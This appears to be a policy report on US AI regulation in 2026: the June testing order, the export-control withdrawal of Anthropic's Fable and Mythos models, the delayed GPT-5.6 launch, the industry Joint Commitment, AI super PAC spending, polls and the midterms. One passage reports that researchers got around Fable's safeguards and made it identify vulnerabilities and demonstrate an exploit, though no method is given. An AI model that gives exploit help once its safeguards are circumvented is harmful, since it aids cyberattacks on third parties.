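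Democrats were somewhat more hopeful. Schatz said the Senate should come back before the election if AI caused a catastrophe, and otherwise take up AI in the lame-duck session. Warner promised on October 1 to keep pushing his bill, though he expected Congress to be away until after November 3.

The lame-duck session began in mid-November, and by early December Congress had not enacted an AI safety law. There was no sign of the markup Cruz had talked about. Kennedy's bill could still pass by unanimous consent if Paul changed his mind, but nothing he said in September suggests he will.

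The election made a deal on the Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz bill less likely. Democrats had won both chambers, so they would control the committees and the schedule from January, and Cantwell was in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. Republicans now had a reason to settle quickly, before they lost control of the text, but Democrats had the same reason to wait as on the FRONTIER Act. The main arguments against waiting were the danger and the time it would take to start a new bill in committee.

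## Executive controls in place of a statute

The Trump administration restricted some of the most capable American models in the summer of 2026 without any new law. It used a 2018 export-control statute to make Anthropic take two models off the market for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. In September, Trump and six AI companies signed a set of safety promises, which Speaker Johnson promoted when reporters asked him about legislation.

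### The June order

The administration's interest in testing grew after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, in April 2026. That spring Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. Trump was due to sign an order on AI in May but pulled it hours before the ceremony because he worried it could slow American companies in the race with China.

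Trump signed a revised version of the executive order on AI testing on June 2. A critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* thought it was almost identical to a leaked draft, except that the voluntary review had been shortened from 90 days to 30. The critic also called it a fairly major win for officials who worried about safety.

The order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about protecting computer networks. Its section on frontier models gave agencies 60 days to set up two things, the first of which is a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A dangerous model would qualify however little computation its developer had used, which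 avoids a weakness of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. But because the test is secret, a company can't work out whether its model will qualify.

The second is a "voluntary framework" under which developers of covered models could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose. These partners would get the model before ordinary customers, and the order sets no limit on how long they could have it to themselves, so the public launch could come more than 30 days after the government first gets access.

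The order also says that nothing in one of its sections authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A company couldn't sue to enforce this disclaimer, because a separate clause says that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. The disclaimer also applies only to that section, so officials keep any powers they have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those laws ten days later.

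### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners working on cyberdefense.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that on June 12 Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone within hours.

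The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, who had by then left his White House job, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic thought it was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the method got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. It also says that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the company is right, the order took an American model off the market over something a Chinese model could also do.

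Some critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the export controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the administration was not seriously alarmed by the model and was using the law to hurt a company it disliked. The Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the company was still fighting that in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

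Anthropic and the government settled the matter through negotiation. The company trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. On June 26, officials let a set of American organizations use Mythos again. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day.

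Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most important new models and to provide staff and computing power for testing them. It was now offering much of what the June order had described as voluntary.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, while Fable was still offline. It said it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had shared their names with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it didn't think this kind of process should become the "long-term default".

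On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The request had therefore delayed the company by at least 12 days.

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, wrote that the news about OpenAI answered a question people had been asking for two weeks about whether Anthropic was getting special treatment. That news makes a pure grudge against Anthropic less likely, but OpenAI received a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic lost a product that customers were already using.

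### How export law can reach a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department usually publishes a list of controlled items, but it can also notify a single company, through an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license for a particular product. The letter can be confidential and takes effect immediately, without public comment. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein says it had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

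To cover people who were merely using Fable through a website, Commerce needed an argument with three steps:

1. A frontier model is technology that export law covers.
2. Letting people use the model "releases" that technology to them.
3. Releasing technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's home country, even if both parties are in the United States.

The third step is an established rule, known as the deemed-export rule. The first is fairly safe, at least for a model's weights.

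The second step is weak because a user types a question and gets an answer without ever seeing the weights or the code, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. In 2016 Commerce explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House, apparently sharing this doubt, passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. A court might ask why that bill was necessary if Commerce already had the power, though legislators sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt about existing law.

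Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival can copy a model through distillation, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of this. If answers let a rival copy the technology, giving it access to the model looks more like releasing the technology. However, the deemed-export rule expressly excludes the version of a program that computers run, even though engineers can, with a lot of effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

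Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that an answer explaining how to build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters didn't work.

The letter's citations gave the order little legal support. One was to a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered the citizens of every foreign country, including allies. The other fits better because it allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, called the legal framework "facially plausible". The *Harvard Law Review* essay, written afterwards, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain", which seems more accurate.

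There is also the practical objection that controls on digital goods have historically fared far worse than controls on physical ones, as Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips, but a company that serves a model online has to identify each user.

#### What a company can do about it

A company that receives such a letter can apply for a license and, if Commerce refuses, appeal within the department. Going to court is harder because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge a federal agency's decision as arbitrary. The company could still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A judge could accept the first argument on the grounds that using a chatbot isn't an export.

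A startup called Legion LegalTech sued in the week of June 22, challenging the order on statutory and constitutional grounds, according to Lawfare. It argued, among other things, that the models' answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some kinds of trade restriction. Commerce lifted the controls about a week later, which gave the government a good argument that the court had nothing left to decide.

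Anthropic had strong reasons to obey first and negotiate afterward. Willfully violating export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. A lawsuit could also have taken months, while the company's best product stayed offline. So the government had a lot of power over a release even with a weak legal theory.

### Is this a licensing system?

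In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concedes that no single step amounts to licensing. But he argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He describes the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI's agreement two weeks later as voluntary "in name only".

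Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to one person having that power in secret. A president could give a new model to his own party before an election and keep it from the other, or delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in. There is no evidence that either has happened, but without public rules it would be hard to find out.

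The secrecy got worse after the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and declined to publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed things outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

People who dislike AI regulation made the same charge. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order was setting up involuntary preapproval from the start, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved it. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, said the new limits threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals.

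The administration's defenders had two replies. The first was that the order's text disclaims licensing. J. Benton Heath makes a legal version of this point in Just Security, arguing that officials could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit system without statutory authority, and that courts would have quickly stopped them if they had tried. That is probably right about a formal system, but OpenAI agreed to a request, which left courts nothing to strike down. The second reply, from Sacks, was that the controls on Anthropic were a last resort against a company that wouldn't fix a dangerous flaw. That may be a fair defense of that decision, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI also had to wait.

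"De facto licensing" is a reasonable description of late June and early July, when two leading developers needed the government's agreement to sell their best models. It is less clear that every new frontier model has needed approval since. Fable went on sale on June 9 without anyone stopping it. A real licensing system would also include published standards, an application and a deadline, and these controls had none of them. Axios' *AI+ Government* used a better name for the administration's case-by-case interventions, "shadow AI policy".

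### The Joint Commitment

On September 29 Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Later that day he had lunch at the White House with the heads of the largest AI companies, and that evening he posted a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signers as Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft came to the lunch but are not on that list. Huang and Zuckerberg had opposed Amodei's call for a slowdown two weeks earlier, so an accord that all of them could sign was unlikely to require much.

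The companies promised four layers of protection, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) summarizes as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. In practice, a company would:

- adopt controls that track what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- give its own oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems
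- hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls work
- set up a committee of its board to read the reports from internal and external auditors.

Companies were already doing some of what the four steps involve. None of the steps makes a company delay a model, give the government access to it or stop training. They resemble the FRONTIER Act's disclosure and auditing duties, but without its fines or licensed verifiers. An auditor's bad report would go to the company's own directors, who could decide to release the model anyway.

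Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that the commitment came with no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. He also said it was "almost like a constitution, in a way", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception, so the commitment may not be completely unenforceable. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

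The text also said that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". This gave Congress only weak encouragement, since the text set no date and covered only measures the companies had already accepted. Still, two weeks after saying that AI needed no new guardrails, Trump had put his name to the idea that some AI rules might one day belong in law. Zuckerberg called the agreement "a start", and Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

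Speaker Johnson used the agreement to explain why he had no bill to offer. Roll Call reported that, when asked about legislation, he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and said Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel". He also said advances in technology had made the House task force's 2024 report obsolete, though two weeks earlier he had cited it as proof that Congress was ready for AI.

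### How these controls compare with a law

The Commerce Department kept Fable from the public for 18 days, and OpenAI's wider launch waited at least 12. Both delays were shorter than the 45 days in Warner's bill, and neither company had to stop training. The order to Anthropic also cut the company's foreign employees off from the two models. Rozenshtein warned that even a narrower control might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The order could hardly have slowed Anthropic's research noticeably in 18 days, though it might have if it had lasted a year.

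The closest thing to these powers in any bill was the FRONTIER Act's emergency power.

| | Export-control letter | June framework | Joint Commitment | FRONTIER Act emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the public read the standard? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time limit | None | 30 days of early government access | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Penalty for ignoring it | Fines and prison | None in the order | None | Up to $10 million a day, and prison |
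| Access to courts | On narrow grounds | Almost none | Almost none | Yes, mostly after a final order |
| Who could end it | The commerce secretary | The president | Any company, for itself | The secretary or a court |

The largest difference is that executive controls are less durable than a statute. Lutnick could impose the controls on a Friday and lift them on a Tuesday, and his successor could do either again without anyone's approval. That makes the power unreliable for people who want AI to slow down. Trump was calling the dangers a hoax within three months of the order to Anthropic, and nothing obliged him to use the same power when a more dangerous model appeared. It is also bad for companies, which can't plan a launch around a standard they haven't seen. With a statute, both groups could have known what to expect, and the next president would have had to follow it or persuade Congress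 to repeal it.

The export-control letter took effect within hours, and an emergency power needs that speed. But it was crude, because it forced Anthropic to withdraw a model worldwide over a flaw that a better filter could fix. Rasser (2026) argued in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government needed options in between.

### Did the president's controls make a law less likely?

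Executive controls may have taken the place of a statute, because they gave Trump less reason to ask for one. In June his officials stretched an export law because they wanted Fable off the market. Without such a law, they would have needed Congress to give them the power, and a request from Trump was about the only thing that could have made Republican leaders hurry. Duball similarly describes the September agreement as a stopgap for legislation that Trump still opposed.

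Almost everyone else saw the June controls as a reason to want a law. Anthropic said that the rules for releasing models "should be codified in strong regulation" and apply equally to all frontier developers. Rozenshtein and Conner wanted Congress to set standards and a process. Several senators wrote to the administration asking about the framework. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed to read the framework before writing its own guardrails. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both introduced three weeks after Fable returned, would have given officials emergency powers with written limits.

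The September agreement came too late to have stopped a bill, because the House had left two weeks earlier and the Senate's talks had already stalled. At most, the agreement made Congress's inaction easier to defend during the campaign.

The other possibility is that Republicans accept restrictions on AI as long as the president controls them. There is good evidence that the administration does. It withdrew an American company's best model from customers worldwide, so Trump's officials clearly had no principled objection to delaying a release. The withdrawal is hard to reconcile with the argument that any delay helps China.

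The evidence about Republicans in Congress is much weaker, because none of them had to vote on the controls. It is easier for members to stay quiet while a president of their own party restricts one company than to vote for a law he opposes. The controls also addressed a fear that most Republicans already shared, that foreigners would use American technology for cyberattacks. A member could accept the controls for that reason and still reject a general rule that made every frontier developer wait.

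The June episode suggests that any bill Trump signed would probably have let his own appointees decide which models to hold back, with few fixed standards and little role for the courts. Hawley's argument for formalizing the government's testing could have appealed to him if his appointees kept that discretion. But such a bill would still have needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and the administration's treatment of Anthropic gave Democrats a good reason not to trust it with that much discretion.

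## Parties, industry money and voters

Members of Congress disagreed about AI within their parties almost as much as between them. Democrats generally favored stricter regulation than Republicans, but lawmakers on both sides were "all over the map", as Touchberry reported in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (2026). Nine days later, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) still described little agreement on what to do. A bill to slow AI needed support from several groups, and a concession that won over one often drove away another.

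### Who wanted what

| Group | Examples | What they wanted | What they would probably accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House and its advisers | Trump, Vance, Sacks | Fast development and a free hand for the president | Preemption with few federal duties |
| Republican leaders | Johnson, Thune, Cruz | One national rule, and no vote that split the party | Preemption; for Thune and Cruz, perhaps some safety duties in return |
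| Libertarian Republicans | Paul | No broad mandates on industry | A committee to study the subject |
| Populist Republicans | Hawley, Blackburn | Protection from big technology companies for children, workers and artists | Testing, liability and child-safety bills |
| China hawks | Jim Banks, Brian Mast | A secure American lead over China | Limits on chip exports |
| Democrats for binding standards | Trahan, Cantwell, Warner, Lieu | Federal rules that companies have to follow | Testing, audits and emergency shutdowns, with little preemption |
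| Progressives for bans | Sanders, Casar, Ocasio-Cortez | A halt to superintelligence or to new data centers | Probably milder limits too, as a first step |
| Industry-friendly Democrats | Few said so openly | Growth under one set of rules | A federal standard that replaces state laws |

The groups overlap, and some people don't fit any of them. Kennedy, Obernolte and Nathaniel Moran wrote safety bills but don't share the populists' hostility to the companies.

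Trump's circle was at first divided over AI regulation. Just after the 2024 election, Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted that some of his advisers strongly opposed regulation, while Elon Musk worried about the risks and thought governments needed to act. The opponents of regulation won, and the group later looked more united. But in March 2026, Transformer reported that the Commerce Department and the White House appeared to be feuding over a separate issue, new rules for chip exports.

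The populists were the only Republican group that wanted to restrict AI companies at home, and they were few. They had the most influence when they were trying to block a measure. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts how the moratorium on state AI laws failed after Blackburn abandoned her deal with Cruz. One senator could have that effect because the bill had a thin majority, but passing a testing law would have taken 60 votes.

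Industry-friendly Democrats are hard to count. Super PACs funded by the AI industry backed some Democratic candidates, such as Ben McAdams in Utah, but candidates can receive that support without asking for it or agreeing with the donor. Being friendly to AI companies was also unlikely to win votes in a Democratic primary in 2026, so members who favored the industry had good reason not to say so.

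Even with every Democrat in favor, a bill to restrict AI needed 13 Republican votes in the Senate. Only three Republican senators, Hawley, Blackburn and Kennedy, had openly backed either mandatory testing or a kill switch. In the House, a united Democratic party needed only three Republicans, and three had sponsored the FRONTIER Act. But Democrats were not united behind a bill that would override state laws, and Speaker Johnson would not schedule a vote. His control of the floor may have been the main obstacle in the House.

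### Limits on selling chips abroad

Some Republicans who would not restrict what American companies build were willing to restrict what those companies sell abroad. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote the GAIN AI Act with Elizabeth Warren. It would have made chipmakers offer their most advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China, and the Senate included it in its version of the defense authorization bill in October 2025. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, backed a bill to let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. His committee approved it by a large majority in January 2026.

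Competition with China was an argument for these bills, and they would not have slowed American AI. If Nvidia had to serve American buyers first, those buyers might even have expanded their data centers faster. A Republican's vote for chip controls was therefore little sign of support for a training limit.

The chip bills still failed to become law before the midterms. The White House opposed the GAIN AI Act, and negotiators left it out of the final defense bill in December 2025, the same month Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China.

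Nvidia spent $1.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, up from $80,000 a year earlier, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Meta spent three times as much that quarter, $5.8 million, but could not get preemption into the same bill that left out the chip limits. Trump had wanted preemption in and the chip limits out. The simplest explanation for the different results is that keeping a provision out of a must-pass bill is much easier than getting one in.

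### The two campaign networks

Companies and their executives also spent money on elections, mostly through super PACs. Super PACs are political committees that report to the Federal Election Commission and can raise and spend unlimited amounts, as long as they don't give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

By election day, AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, with $50.2 million helping Democrats and $28.8 million helping Republicans, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) by Molly White, a writer who tracks these reports. News coverage often combined this with the cryptocurrency industry's much larger spending, for a total of about $250 million. The night's most famous failed spending, $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, came from the crypto industry.

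The $79 million did not all push in one direction, because two networks were fighting each other:

- Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.
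- Public First wanted stronger safeguards, and began a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic donated $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, as Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* reported.

Anthropic required that its donations to the nonprofit not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). That condition matters less than it seems, because the donations can pay for staff and issue advertising, which frees other donors' money for campaigns.

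The Federal Election Commission's figures are also less transparent than they should be. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

### Where the money went

By Sledge's count, the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator who helped write the RAISE Act, was running in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him, but Public First spent almost twice as much defending him.

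| Race | Main AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th district, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores; about $15 million from Public First for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million, linked to Leading the Future, for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
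| Alabama's 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| North Carolina's 1st district | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; $612,000 from the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance against her in the general election | Buckhout lost in November |
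| Colorado's 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

The November results come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The South Carolina figure is a range because White gives a lower number than Stan.

Leading the Future became cautious after the New York primary. By October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on general elections and still had $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny. Sledge found that contested general elections received 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending. Most of Leading the Future's late money went to safe seats.

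*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains why crypto super PACs spend small amounts on candidates who are going to win anyway. The spending rewards friends and improves the group's win rate. The crypto network Fairshake advertised a win rate of about 92%, but its candidates won only 10 of 18 competitive races. Win rates for AI groups deserve the same suspicion.

The ads mostly avoided AI policy, the subject the donors cared about. Bellingcat researchers analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior" (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). Voters who saw these ads learned nothing about AI policy from them, so the election results are weak evidence of how those voters felt about it.

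Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. That is a fair assessment of Leading the Future, which lost the one competitive general election where it spent heavily. Public First had a better but still mixed record. It won in Colorado but lost in Alabama and in the New York race that mattered most to it.

### Did the money change votes in Congress?

There is no good evidence that campaign money changed a vote on slowing AI, because Congress held almost no such votes. Objections stopped Kennedy's and Warner's bills before anyone voted, and the other bills never left committee. Without roll calls, nobody can compare members who had received AI money with similar members who hadn't.

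The timing also counts against the idea that industry money created the opposition to AI regulation. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025 and Cruz was promoting preemption by June, before Leading the Future existed. The group would naturally support members who already opposed regulation, so money and votes would be strongly correlated even if the money changed nobody's mind.

Leading the Future did not get the preemption law it wanted either, because Congress left it out of the defense bill four months after the group launched. Congress also passed no restrictions, which suited the group, but the president and Republican leaders opposed restrictions for their own reasons.

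Industry money could have influenced members of Congress by making them afraid. Crypto groups spent $40 million on the 2024 Ohio Senate race and took credit when Brown lost his seat. White thinks much of their leverage in Congress came from members' fear of being the next target. If that kind of fear kept a member quiet about AI, the voting record wouldn't show it. Leading the Future clearly hoped to create the same fear by targeting Bores.

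If the spending against Bores was meant to intimidate other candidates, he was a poor choice of example. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the district was going to elect a supporter of regulation either way. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites a Semafor analysis which found that Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers in the fall, so those candidates do not seem to have been intimidated.

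Trump's opposition was probably enough to deter most Republicans from backing such a law. Kennedy, who complained about his party's lack of appetite for AI bills, did not blame donors. Fear of Leading the Future might still have mattered among Republicans, who risk losing a primary if they anger both the president and a rich donor.

### What voters told pollsters

Most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, soon after the heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown. In the poll, 64% said the pace was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Among party supporters, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast" (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error is 2.9 points for the whole sample and larger for each party, so it is safer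 to say that about half of Republicans chose "too fast" than that a majority did.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half gave that much importance to competing with China, the main reason Republican leaders gave for doing nothing.

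*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a less dramatic result from a second September poll, of 1,502 registered voters. Half said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last when the pollsters listed 13 issues and asked which ones people cared about. A new organization founded by Bores commissioned the poll and would surely have preferred to report that voters cared a lot about AI, which makes the low ranking more believable.

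In the same poll, voters in both parties wanted the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI. That result is much less informative, because few people will side with billionaires on such a question and a legislator can't tell from it which bill to vote for.

#### Why a majority did not produce a law

Issues at the bottom of voters' list of priorities change few votes, so they are unlikely to unseat a member of Congress. Suppose a Republican won a House seat by 165,000 votes to 135,000. With the same turnout, the member would lose the next election if just over 15,000 supporters switched to the Democrat. If 54% of the member's supporters, or about 89,000 people, think AI is moving too fast, about one in six of them would have to switch because of it. Very few Republican voters who ranked AI below 12 other issues would do that.

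The preference was also vague. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a ban on superintelligence, two weeks of testing, or only a rule keeping their children off chatbots, so backers of Hawley's, Trahan's and Sanders's bills could all cite the same 64% as support. Some of that 64% must also have held a competing preference, because about half of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to promote technological innovation.

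Neither party stood to gain much by acting. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of adults chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of the issue, a Republican who defied him would not obviously win votes from people who distrust both parties.

### AI in the campaign

Voters' unease about AI was vague until someone proposed a data center nearby. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won in South Carolina, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Sherrod Brown called Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centers, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarizes a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton.

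Republicans and their allies tried the opposite message in some places. In the Kansas Senate race, which the Democrat also won, Alliance for a Better Future paid for an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit".

On the same day, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers and, by Stan's count, took the restrictive side in 40. The measures varied a lot. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, set financial and operational conditions for large operators that want tax breaks.

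These votes are better evidence of opposition than any poll because they had real consequences. Voters could also reject a data center even if they cared more about the cost of living. But opponents mostly talked about electricity bills, water and pollution, so someone who voted against a data center in their town may not object to one in the next state, or to the models that companies train there. The towns were also not a random sample, because these votes usually happen where a project has already made people angry.

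#### Did AI decide the election?

In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Lori Trahan (2026) cites exit polls in which voters called AI and data centers a major factor in their choice for Congress, and she concludes that candidates who promised rules on AI won. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to growing anxiety about AI. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) writes that opposition to data centers played a role in several key races.

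Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, disagrees, arguing in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. He has the better case. A Democrat who tells an exit pollster that AI was a major factor may have been voting for Democrats for 20 years. Voters were also angry about high prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran, as Newton acknowledged. Democrats won in so many places, including a Kansas Senate seat for the first time since 1932, that a national swing explains the results better than any one issue. AI may have added a little to that swing, most plausibly where data centers were already a local controversy.

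Whether Republicans lost seats over AI or over prices hardly matters for a restriction before the midterms, since the election came too late to influence one. But it affects the pressure on the surviving Republicans, some of whom will want to vote for a safety bill quickly if they believe their colleagues lost because of AI rather than prices.

### What the Democratic win changes

From January 2027, Democrats will chair the committees and can issue subpoenas, as Bracy notes in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked about how many the party would issue. Franzen (2026) writes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats can also use spending talks and confirmations to pressure the administration.

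The votes in Congress will also change a lot. On election night, the Associated Press counted at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that Democrats had flipped. Added to their 2024 results, and ignoring any seats they lost, those gains give Democrats at least 54 senators and 240 House members. Hashim's upper estimate the next morning was 56 senators and 261 House members.

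| Republicans needed, with every Democrat in favor | 2025–26 | With 54 senators and 240 House members | With 56 senators and 261 House members |
|---|---|---|---|
| To pass the House | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| To end a Senate filibuster | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| To override a veto in the House | 75 | 50 | 29 |
| To override a veto in the Senate | 20 | 13 | 11 |

The filibuster becomes a much smaller obstacle. Hawley and Kennedy would supply two of the four to six votes needed to overcome it on a bill they liked, and Hashim expects defeat to make other Republicans more willing to oppose Trump. But Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump still has the veto. An override would need far more Republicans than have ever supported an AI safety bill.

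Democrats also want a stronger bill than they did before. Trahan wrote on December 1 that the FRONTIER Act "once felt like the best we could hope for" under Republican control. Her updated version would place independent evaluators inside the largest companies and require developers to report near misses. The government could order a company to fix a specific problem, and could pause a model whenever its developer failed to deal adequately with catastrophic risk. The July bill allowed a pause only for an "imminent" risk. Casar, who called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", may prefer the stronger bill, but it gives Trump more reasons to veto it.

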